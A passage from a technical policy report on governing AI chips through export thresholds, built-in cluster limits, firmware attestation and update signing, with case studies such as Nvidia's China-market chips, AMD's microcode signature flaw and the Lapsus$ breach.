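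The next change loosened the rules. From 15 January 2026, BIS would consider licences for China case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The new TPP ceiling was nearly nine times the H20's limit of 2,400, though chips below it still needed a licence. The total performance of each product sent to China could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a presidential proclamation that added a 25% tariff on covered chips that entered the United States on their way to customers elsewhere.

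Few H200 sales seem to have followed. In March, Alper and Nellis of Reuters wrote that security requirements were holding up the shipments. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have attached to the defence bill, would bar sales of newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

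A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applied a limit to data centres instead of single chips. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s, which agrees with 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758. Linked data centres count together. Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

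| Date | What officials measured | Limit | Nvidia chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Speed and links together | TPP of 4,800 and 600 GB/s | A800 and H800 stayed below on links |
| October 2023 | Speed, alone or with density | TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for dense chips | H20 stayed below |
| April 2025 | Memory and link bandwidth | The H20's own level | H20 needed a licence |
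| January 2026 | Speed and memory bandwidth | TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s, for case-by-case review | H200 qualified for review |
| November 2026 | Total speed available to certain customers | TPP of 12,000,000 | About 750 H200s reach it |

About once a year, officials changed which quantity the rules measured, and that is harder to accommodate in fixed silicon than a new limit on the same quantity. A chip with a hardwired cap on its links could not have adapted to a rule about density or memory, even if an official could have adjusted the cap. The November rule would be harder still to build into a chip, because it depends on who owns the customer. BIS is taking comments on that rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as points for companies to contest.

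### Thresholds for training

Rules for AI developers use a different quantity, the total number of operations in a training run. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training.

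The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a single threshold fixed in a chip sold worldwide could not match both. The European Commission can also amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend annual updates to the definitions in California's law.

### How Nvidia slowed its chips for China

Chipmakers routinely sell one design at several speeds. They build more processing units into each chip than they need, then test the chip and turn off the defective units. The full Hopper design has 144 main processing units, for example, but the fastest H100 uses 132. A maker can turn off working units in the same way to create a slower product.

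The maker can record the choice in fuses that the chip reads each time it starts, leave connections out of the package around the chip, or have signed firmware apply the limit. A later firmware release could lift a limit applied by firmware. Settings that owners can access are much less reliable. In 2009, some buyers of AMD's Phenom II processors turned disabled cores back on through a BIOS option.

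Nvidia has not published which method it used for the A800, H800 or H20. The link speeds suggest that it turned off whole links on the A800 and H800. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so keeping 8 of the A100's 12 links, or 8 of the H100's 18, gives exactly the 400 gigabytes per second of the A800 and H800. The H20 reportedly has 78 active units, 59% of the H100's number, but only 15% of its peak speed on AI calculations. If the count is right, Nvidia must have slowed the remaining units as well as disabling others.

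There is better evidence that the A800's limit was hard to undo. The 2022 rule covered chips that had fast links or could be programmed to have them, so a limit that an ordinary update could lift might not have satisfied it. Nvidia said in November 2022 that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. This suggests fuses or missing connections, but the statement is Nvidia's own and doesn't rule out protected firmware. Software can change NVLink settings on Hopper chips, so firmware could plausibly restrict the H800's links, but this doesn't show that it does.

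The laboratory test in the January 2026 rule checks a chip's speed, memory and links before export, and the exporter must explain any change in specifications since launch. The rule does not mention testing whether an owner could raise those figures later, so the test would not settle that question either.

The A800 appeared within weeks of the October 2022 rule, far too soon for Nvidia to have designed a new chip. Nvidia could comply this quickly because it was configuring chips it had not yet sold. When the rules changed again, it had no comparable way to update the chips it had already sold.

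### The fixed set

Limits on one chip's speed don't stop a buyer from linking many chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set, which allows fast links only within a pre-authorised group. One aim, quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), was to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer". Governments could then restrict only large clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents this as more targeted than restricting access to the chips themselves.

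*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that a designer could fix the limit in circuits or put it in firmware. O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining a fixed mechanism with an adjustable number. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and an authority would control how many chips received the keys to decrypt it. The authority could then enlarge a group by issuing more keys, without changing the circuits. Future chips may include the necessary encryption hardware anyway.

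The limit could also be moved out of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes network equipment with a physical switch that sets its speed to either about 1 megabit per second or the standard 400 gigabits per second. An inspector could see the switch's position, and officials could change the limit by replacing the equipment. But the switch only helps where inspectors can visit, so it would do little about smuggled chips.

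All of these limits work because training needs far more communication than answering users' questions does. During training, copies of a model on different machines must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each copy computes from its share of the data. Copies that only answer questions don't need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two machines with two A100s each. Training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second for this set-up.

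Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone for many steps before it exchanges results. Exchanging results every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which still takes about 28 hours to send at 1 megabyte per second. They conclude that the limit withstands basic evasion, though they acknowledge that their test was small and in some ways unrealistic.

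The margin is finite, even for a very large model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes. Suppose several groups of machines each train a copy, with steps of 10 seconds and an exchange every 500 steps. They would compute for 83 minutes and then spend

1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1.34 million seconds, or about 15.5 days,

on each exchange. To spend no more time communicating than computing, they would have to reduce the data by a further factor of about 270. That sounds comfortable, but DiLoCo alone reduced traffic a hundredfold in the test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects fixed sets to lose effectiveness quickly as distributed training improves, and recommends them only alongside other mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

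Legitimate work can also approach or exceed the limit. In the same tests, generating images at one request every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, so a busier service might well exceed 1 megabyte per second. Loading a model onto the machines briefly exceeded the limit. If the limit were fixed in a chip's circuits, better training methods could make it too loose while new uses made it too strict, and no single correction would solve both problems.

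A US draft rule took up the idea in 2026. The draft that Alper and Nellis saw would have required licences even for some installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. For an exemption, the exporter would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to run software that prevented anyone from linking them into a cluster. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

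### How fast a limit ages

Even if officials never revise a threshold, the capabilities attainable below it grow, because developers learn to do more with the same computation. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More and more people can then afford the capability.

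Suppose a certain capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of 3 every year. After four years it takes

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁶ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

A limit of 10²⁶ would by then allow 81 times as much computation as the capability needs. If the yearly factor is 6, the requirement falls to

10²⁶ ÷ 6⁴ = 10²⁶ ÷ 1,296 ≈ 7.7 × 10²² operations.

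Doubling the yearly rate makes the result 16 times smaller, so a designer would need to know the rate quite precisely, but no one knows it that precisely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need for a given performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. Over four years, that range puts the requirement between 1.3 × 10²³ and 9.3 × 10²⁴. A yearly factor of 6 is slightly above the 95% range. Past averages may also be a poor guide, since a single new method can bring several years' improvement at once.

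The same calculation applies to a cluster cap. Suppose a fixed set allows 1,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly one thirty-second of 10²⁶. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the set can train the capability after about 3.2 years, and at a factor of 6 it can do so after 1.9 years. An owner willing to train for a year instead of 90 days would reach that point sooner.

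These times are short compared with the life of a chip. If designers chose the cap when work on the chip began and development took 18 months, CNAS's fastest estimate, the cap would give useful protection for less than two of the chip's roughly three years in service at the slower of these rates, and for about five months at the faster one. If development took four years, the cap would be too loose before anyone bought a chip.

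This assumes that the authority wants to prevent a particular capability. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise instead, because leading developers use more computation over time and a fixed number would soon cover ordinary models too. The choice between these aims is political, and it can change after the chip has gone on sale.

### Ratios

One reply is that some limits stay useful longer than plain numbers because they adjust to circumstances. The January 2026 rule, for example, caps shipments to China at half of shipments to American customers. If American customers buy twice as many H200s, twice as many can go to China without officials revising the rule. But a chip has no access to its maker's sales figures, so officials have to apply this ratio outside the chip.

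Limits that a chip enforces as ratios can still become outdated. Performance density is the ratio of a chip's performance to its area, and better manufacturing fits more performance into each square millimetre, so a fixed density limit covers more and more ordinary chips. A designer could instead limit the bandwidth of a chip's links in proportion to its speed, which would suit faster generations better than a fixed bandwidth limit. Methods like DiLoCo would still make this limit less effective, because they reduce how much communication each operation needs.

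Measuring clusters by total TPP has a similar advantage over counting chips. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a cluster reaches the November threshold of 12,000,000 with about 330 B200s, compared with 758 H200s. The threshold doesn't need to be revised as chips get faster, but it doesn't account for better algorithms.

### Limits that move in one direction

A designer could also build in a limit that can only be lowered. Suppose a chip leaves the factory with a limit of 1,024 chips per cluster and ten fuses, each of which halves the limit when set by an authorised command. To follow a requirement that falls by a factor of 3 a year, the authority would set about six fuses in four years, or all ten if the requirement falls by a factor of 6 a year.

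Under this arrangement, someone who stole the authority's signing key could only tighten the limit, which would allow sabotage but not evasion. However, an owner may refuse the command, just as they may refuse a patch. To avoid this, the chip could lower its own limit on a schedule, but the designers would have to forecast the rate. If they planned for a factor of 3 a year and the true figure was 1.8, the limit would be about 7.7 times too strict after four years. If the true figure was 6, it would be 16 times too loose.

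A limit that could only be lowered would also have suited the export rules badly. Officials tightened the rules in October 2023 and April 2025, loosened them in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. Permanently lowering a chip's limit to a TPP of 2,400 in 2023 would have left its owner with that limit even after officials became willing to consider chips almost nine times as fast.

| Limit | If it proves too loose | If it proves too strict |
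|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The public bears the risk until the chips retire | Owners lose performance until they buy new chips |
| Can only tighten | The authority can correct it, if the command reaches the chip | Owners bear the loss permanently |
| Can only loosen | The public bears the risk until the chips retire | The authority can correct it |
| Adjustable both ways | The authority can correct it, if owners install the change | The authority can correct it, but a stolen key could remove the limit |

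Limits that are too strict and limits that are too loose harm different people, so it is hard to choose a direction on technical grounds alone. As with a faulty licence check, owners are the first to notice when a limit is too strict, so political pressure would probably favour loosening. A ceiling that cannot be raised prevents loosening under this pressure, but it also cannot be corrected if it was set too low by mistake.

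Temporary permission could correct both kinds of error. The silicon would enforce a strict default, and an expiring licence would raise it for approved owners without changing the chip. The authority could follow an overly generous licence with a smaller one, and an overly strict default would hardly affect approved owners. But the default would still become outdated, as would the exemption for small clusters in flexHEG's baseline rules. At a factor of 3 a year, a default of 64 chips would be equivalent after four years to 5,184 chips at the start.

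## Whether outsiders can tell which firmware a chip is running

An authority that changes a limit through firmware needs to know which chips have installed the change. If it can't tell from outside whether a chip has last year's limit or this year's, firmware loses much of its advantage over hardwired limits.

Rival states have even more need to know which firmware a chip is running. A government that restricts its own training runs under a treaty will want proof that the other side's chips follow the agreed rules. O'Gara and colleagues point out that without such proof, each side may suspect the other of cheating and race ahead to avoid falling behind.

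Measured boot and attestation can together prove to an outsider which firmware a chip has loaded. In measured boot, the chip records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of firmware during startup. In attestation, the chip signs that record and sends it to the outsider. The signed record can show which of several validly signed versions is loaded, whereas secure boot only blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature.

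### A new secret at every layer

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, publishes a scheme for measured boot called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the starting point. Each chip holds its own device secret, which only a small trusted component, the DICE engine, can read. After a reset, the engine computes the fingerprint of the first piece of code and mixes it with the device secret:

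S₁ = HMAC(U, H(C₁))

U is the device secret, C₁ is the code and H is the fingerprint function. HMAC is a standard way to mix a secret with other data so that nobody can recover the secret from the result. The engine then shuts off access to U and starts the code, which receives S₁.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats this step at each later layer, using the previous layer's secret in place of the device secret. In simplified form, a chip with three layers of code computes two more secrets:

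S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(C₂))

S₃ = HMAC(S₂, H(C₃))

Suppose someone changes one byte in layer two to raise a cluster limit from 64 chips to 65. S₁ stays the same because neither the device secret nor the code in layer one has changed. But H(C₂) changes, so S₂ does too. S₃ also changes, even though nobody touched layer three, because the chip computes it from S₂. With 256-bit secrets, the chance that a new value matches the old one by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

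Outsiders never see these secrets. Each layer uses its secret to derive a private key and a public key. The previous layer signs a certificate that contains this public key and the fingerprint of the layer's code. The certificates form a chain that leads back to a key the manufacturer certified. In the example, layer one's certificate would look normal and layer two's would show an unfamiliar fingerprint, so an outsider could tell that the change was in layer two.

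Each layer must destroy or lock away its own secret before the next one starts. Otherwise, altered code in layer two could obtain S₁, compute the S₂ that belongs to the approved code, and impersonate that code. Altered code in layer two can still report a false measurement of layer three, because layer two takes that measurement. But it cannot hide its own fingerprint, which layer one has already signed. An outsider therefore has to check the layers in order and disregard anything reported by the first bad layer or the layers after it.

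The scheme also depends on who knows the device secret. The Trusted Computing Group's standard allows for the manufacturer knowing it, and a manufacturer that kept a copy could forge a report for any firmware. Google's profile includes an option to prevent this by having the chip generate part of the secret itself and never reveal it. An attacker who extracted the secret from a chip could also forge reports, which limits all evidence of this kind.

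The engine can be fixed or updatable. If the manufacturer updates it, the chip's identity normally stays the same, because nothing measures the engine. Under the standard, customers must trust such updates. This is a good reason to hardwire the engine, even in a chip whose rules are all in firmware.

### From challenge to verdict

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has an architecture called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) that defines common terms and roles for attestation. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) dates the architecture to January 2023 and a standard format for the signed claims to 2025. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, uses the same roles. The table applies them to a licensing authority checking a graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia.

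| RATS role | What it does | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence | The GPU |
| Endorser | Supplies certificates and the expected fingerprints | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with what it should be | Nvidia, the authority or a third party |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The authority |

Another standard, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), defines the messages that request and carry a device's measurements. An attestation of an Nvidia GPU then goes roughly as follows, according to *EnclaveX* (2026) and a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum:

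1. The verifier picks a fresh random number and sends it to the computer that contains the GPU.
2. The driver passes the number to a processor inside the GPU, which returns its measurements and the number in a signed report.
3. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates from the GPU's attestation key, through its permanent identity key, to Nvidia. It also asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
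4. The verifier reads the firmware versions in the report and fetches Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and issues a result.
6. The authority decides what to do, such as whether to grant the next licence.

The random number stops an owner from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the firmware. The driver cannot forge a report, because it doesn't have the GPU's signing key, but it can block one.

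A good result at step 5 does not mean that the firmware is current. If a GPU has version 5 and the authority requires version 6, the verifier will fetch the reference values for version 5 and they will match, so the authority has to reject version 5 under its own policy. RATS allows for this by separating the verifier's rules for judging evidence from the relying party's rules for acting on it.

### What Nvidia's attestation covers

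Nvidia already runs the services that these steps need: an online verifier, a store of reference values and a service that reports revoked certificates. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the checks behind each result, including whether the random number matches, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging features are enabled. It also gives the exact driver and firmware versions, so an authority could require a minimum version without changing the chip.

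According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the reference-value service, the measurements cover hardware settings, firmware, the hardware's state during start-up and some settings that can change while the GPU is running. They also cover the small programs the driver loads onto the GPU. The measurements would probably cover a licence check in the GPU's firmware.

GPU attestation would not cover a check in the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a forum user reports altering the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system and finding that attestation still passed. A reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware it receives from the driver but does not check the driver directly. The computer's main processor would have to attest to the driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026)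 describes a setup in which an outsider checks reports from both an Intel processor and the GPU.

Verifying a limit on cluster size requires evidence from network cards and switches as well as GPUs, because they also control which chips can communicate. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that several of its network chips and its sixth-generation NVLink switch support attestation over SPDM, but the reference lists for these devices include only measurements that affect security. A cluster-size limit might not count as a security setting, in which case an authority would need NVIDIA to add its measurement to the lists.

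These are working commercial services, but their main purpose is to reassure customers who send private data to rented machines. Ansari considers Nvidia's version the most relevant to AI governance because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. However, an earlier assessment that Ansari cites found detailed checks of a customer's workload "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though identifying the firmware is much easier.

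### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Nvidia's firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot examine the code that measures the rest of the firmware. Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for a root of trust, with published circuits, ROM and firmware. Chipmakers can build Caliptra into data-centre processors, including GPUs and other AI chips, while OpenTitan began as a separate security chip.

| Design | Fixed at manufacture | Updatable |
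|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's GPU attestation | Start-up ROM and a permanent identity key | The first stage after the ROM, the program that manages the GPU, and other firmware |
| Caliptra | Circuits and ROM | The first stage after the ROM, and the firmware that answers requests |
| OpenTitan | Circuits, ROM and the public keys in it | The first stage after the ROM, and the owner's software |

OpenTitan is the further along of the open designs. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks containing the first chips, made by Nuvoton, were on sale, and that Google expected to deploy the chips in its data centres later that year. These chips support a quantum-resistant signature for secure boot. A second generation, now in development, will use newer quantum-resistant methods for attestation as well.

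An OpenTitan security chip in a Chromebook cannot show which firmware an AI accelerator is running. OpenTitan may contribute more to AI chips through Caliptra. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, confirms that Caliptra is reusing parts of OpenTitan's design.

The Caliptra specification has reached revision 2.1. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists compatible versions up to 2.0 but names no products that contain them, so it shows little about how many chipmakers have adopted the design. NCC Group (2023) reviewed an early version for Microsoft, which at least shows serious interest from a large buyer of AI chips.

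CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's circuits, ROM and firmware separate version numbers. A chip with version 1.0 of the circuits and ROM can run firmware 1.2, so the maker can correct the firmware for years after manufacture. Only new chips can contain a corrected ROM, but new firmware might work around a ROM mistake that affects a later step. It couldn't safely repair a mistake in how the ROM checks or measures the first updatable stage, because the ROM does this before any firmware starts.

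To avoid this risk, a designer could add a way to patch the ROM, as OpenTitan proposes for some security blocks. But outsiders would then also need to know which patches a chip had loaded, so something would have to measure those patches.

Caliptra's firmware disables attestation if a reset interrupts an operation, because the chip's internal state may be corrupt, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0*. This prevents a damaged record from passing as a good one, but it can leave an honest owner with a chip that cannot prove which firmware it is running. An authority that treated every missing report as cheating would punish some owners for a technical fault.

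Even in an open design, small settings can change what a report means. Osorio's *[mask_rom] Add ROM_EXT measurement to the keymgr* added a fuse to OpenTitan that determines whether the ROM puts the fingerprint of the first updatable stage into the chip's attestation identity. If the fuse is off, that stage has to include its own fingerprint. An outsider who didn't know the setting might trust a stage that had supplied its own fingerprint.

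### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint identifies the code a chip loaded, but an attacker who exploits a flaw may change that code in memory without changing the fingerprint. The Trusted Computing Group's draft includes a warning flag for code that is not measured again after loading. Nvidia's measurements of running settings cover some later changes, but they cannot show that all the code in memory is unchanged since loading.

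Where rollback protection doesn't stop owners from returning to old firmware after passing a check, an authority may need to repeat the check at unpredictable times. Suppose it sends challenges at random, on average once every eight hours, and demands a reply sooner than a chip could restart. An owner who ran outdated firmware for eight hours would have a 37% chance of receiving no challenge. The chance of escaping through ten such sessions would be

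e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

This works only for chips the authority can reach. A data centre with no outside connection would need an inspector or a trusted device on site to issue the challenges.

Undeclared chips are a larger gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that signed certificates from declared chips give no information about a hidden cluster. Attestation is therefore most useful alongside another way of counting chips, such as sales records.

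A limit hardwired into a chip's gates may not appear in an attestation, because the Trusted Computing Group's draft does not require measurements to include values that are physically unchangeable. An outsider would have to infer the limit from the chip's model and trust that the factory built every chip of that model the same way. Checking the gates would mean taking some chips apart, as Petrie proposes for his off-switch. A firmware rule is therefore easier to check remotely than a hardwired one, provided that the outsider trusts the part that does the measuring.

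The check also depends on the vendor's reference values. Nvidia generates them when it builds its firmware, then signs and stores them. If Nvidia made a special version for one government and published matching reference values, that version would pass. Running the verifier elsewhere would not help much. Intel offers a verification service for machines with Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's service still checks the GPU. Open-source verifiers also need reference values to compare against.

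Using Nvidia's attestation service also reduces a chip owner's privacy. Nvidia says the service collects internet addresses and each GPU's unique identity. A Chinese data centre operator that used it would reveal to an American company which chips it had and roughly where they were. An owner could disclose less by downloading the reference values in advance and checking its GPUs locally, but it would still need recent information from Nvidia to check for revoked certificates.

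People who have not seen the code of closed firmware cannot tell from its fingerprint what the firmware does. A Chinese regulator could confirm that a GPU had the firmware Nvidia released and still not know whether it contained a kill switch. Similarly, an American regulator that asked Nvidia to add a licence check could not confirm from the fingerprint alone that the check worked.

### Rebuilding firmware from its source code

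Publishing firmware source code does not prove that a chip is running it, because the vendor might install a different program. With reproducible builds, the developers specify every detail of how the source code becomes a finished program, so that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file. An outsider can then compute that file's fingerprint and compare it with the one the chip reports.

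*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to safety software that runs in a protected area of a computer. A user computes the expected fingerprint from the open-source program and checks that it matches the one in the signed report. Independent testers already rebuild ordinary software and publish whether the results match, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes. A similar group could do this for chip firmware so that each regulator would not have to.

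Compiled files can differ because of the date, the folder names or the compiler's version, so the method requires developers to remove or fix all of these. Outsiders cannot reproduce the signature without the vendor's secret key, so the code needs a fingerprint that excludes the signature. If everyone rebuilds the firmware with the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same compromised result.

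A successful rebuild shows which source code a chip loaded, but someone still has to read that code. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra to find out, among other things, whether the chip could silently drop a measurement, whether signing leaked information about the device's secrets, and whether a chip in debugging mode could still produce certificates that appeared to come from the vendor. CHIPS Alliance (2025) says that auditors have since reviewed Caliptra's circuits, ROM and firmware under an industry programme. Such audits can find serious mistakes but cannot guarantee that none remain.

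Nvidia is unlikely to publish all of its firmware, but it might agree to let inspectors from several governments read the source code in a secure room, build it there on computers they had checked, and leave with only the fingerprint. Each government could then look for that fingerprint in attestations without holding a copy of the code. A review could still miss problems in such a large program, and companies outside the arrangement would have to trust the inspectors' judgment.

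Neither method can verify the ROM that measures the firmware. A ROM designed to give false measurements could report the approved fingerprint for any code. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that automated checks have to end somewhere, after which trust depends on design reviews, factory audits and physical security. Relying on these is easier to accept for a small fixed ROM, which experts can examine once for each chip design, than for firmware that changes often.

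Frequent updates could leave auditors too little time to check each release. The earliest flexHEG releases might last only a month, so an audit that took six weeks would finish after the release had expired. Auditors could save time by examining only the differences between releases, but a small change can have large effects elsewhere in a program.

Keeping numerical limits separate from the code that enforces them would help. Google's DICE profile records code and configuration as separate inputs, and if the chip records only a fingerprint of the configuration, the certificate must include the original data. If officials lowered a cluster limit from 1,024 chips to 512, outsiders would see the same code fingerprint and could read the new number. They would not need to audit the code again, as long as the earlier audit had covered the full range of permitted numbers. The profile also allows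 hidden inputs that appear in no certificate, so an authority would have to make sure that nothing affecting a rule was recorded only in those inputs.

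## Who signs updates, and what the update channel itself puts at risk

Attestation can show an outsider which firmware a chip has started, but the chip will start any firmware with a valid signature. Anyone who can produce a valid signature can rewrite or remove a firmware governance feature. This creates four dangers: the chip may accept signatures it should reject, someone may steal the signing key, the rightful signer may release something by mistake, or the signer may misuse the key, willingly or under a government's orders. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against another. For example, requiring more signers doesn't help if the chip accepts forged signatures.

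### AMD's faulty signature check

On 3 February 2025, AMD and Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check the signatures on microcode patches. According to AMD, the flaw was in the ROM code that loads the patches, and it could let someone with administrator rights on a computer load malicious microcode. SecurityWeek noted that such a patch could change how the processor works. AMD's bulletin focuses on customers who rent part of a server and rely on the processor to protect their data from the server's operator, because the flaw could remove that protection.

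The flaw affected five generations of AMD's server processors. AMD did not list the newest, Zen 5, as affected until April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reported that the affected Zen 5 chips included consumer models. AMD said it knew of no attacks that used the flaw, according to *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing.

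AMD wrote a fix fairly quickly. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD had fixed it by 17 December, 83 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025). The companies then waited another 48 days before disclosing the flaw so that customers could install the fix. But computer makers had to build it into new BIOS versions, and AMD did not expect to send them the fix for its newest server processors until April 2025, or for one line of embedded processors until May.

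Some computers still lacked the repair more than a year after the disclosure. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the Linux distribution Ubuntu, explains that an operating-system update cannot fully correct the flaw without a new BIOS. AMD also changed the format of its signatures, so a computer with an old BIOS cannot load the newest microcode. The last release that works on such a computer dates from October 2025, so an owner who never updates the BIOS will also miss later repairs for unrelated flaws. In April 2026, Ubuntu's newest version could handle the change, but work on its older versions was still under way.

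A flaw like this would be more serious in a governance feature, because a chip's owner normally has administrator rights already. AMD's attestation lets a customer confirm that a rented machine has the fix, and a licensing authority could demand the same proof. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring two signatures that the chip checks with different methods and separate code, so that one mistake would not defeat both checks.

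### Nvidia's accidental release

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining shows how a legitimate signer can undo its own rule. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum used graphics cards for huge numbers of repetitive calculations and competed with video-game players for a limited supply. When Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 on 25 February 2021, its driver software roughly halved the card's mining speed. Wuebbling (2021) said in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the aim was to get the cards to gamers. Nvidia sold a separate product to professional miners.

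Nvidia had said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS protected the mining limit, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. But in March, Nvidia published a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. A signature could not have prevented this, because the driver came from Nvidia.

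The correction applied only to new cards. Those shipped from mid-May needed driver 466.27 or later, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). The faulty driver was older but had a higher number, 470.05, because Nvidia numbers different branches of its software separately. A rollback counter that used those numbers would have accepted the faulty driver and rejected the fix. Governance firmware therefore needs a separate security number that always increases.

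Nvidia also extended the limit to three other models that month, but only to newly made cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Nvidia said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change would not affect cards customers had already bought. Firmware can in principle add a rule to chips after sale, but a vendor may be unwilling to take away performance its customers have paid for. A regulator that wanted to restrict existing AI chips might have to compel the vendor as well as the owners.

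A vendor can make accidental releases less likely by signing development software with a key that only its laboratory chips accept. A second organisation could also test each release before adding its own signature, though this would add little protection if it approved everything without testing. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie recommends auditors from outside the chipmaker, which may be more interested in keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers.

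### The theft from Nvidia

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. According to the security company Sophos, the group claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data, apparently including card designs and driver and firmware code. It threatened to publish files about Nvidia's hardware unless the company issued firmware that removed the mining limit from all its cards of that generation. Having the firmware's code was apparently not enough to remove the limit, since the group still wanted Nvidia to issue the update.

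The stolen data also included certificates for signing Windows software. After Lapsus$ leaked them, other attackers used them to make malicious files look genuine, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* explains that older versions of Windows would still load code signed with them. An expiry date protects only machines that enforce it, and a chip would need a reliable clock to do so. Without one, it would need a fuse that its maker could use to cancel the key.

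These certificates are different from the key that authorises firmware on Nvidia's chips, and the published accounts do not report that key as stolen. The theft of the certificates is still a warning about how well a vendor can protect its secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers’ Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023) describes Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included teenagers. An intelligence service could spend far more on stealing a key that would free thousands of AI chips from their restrictions.

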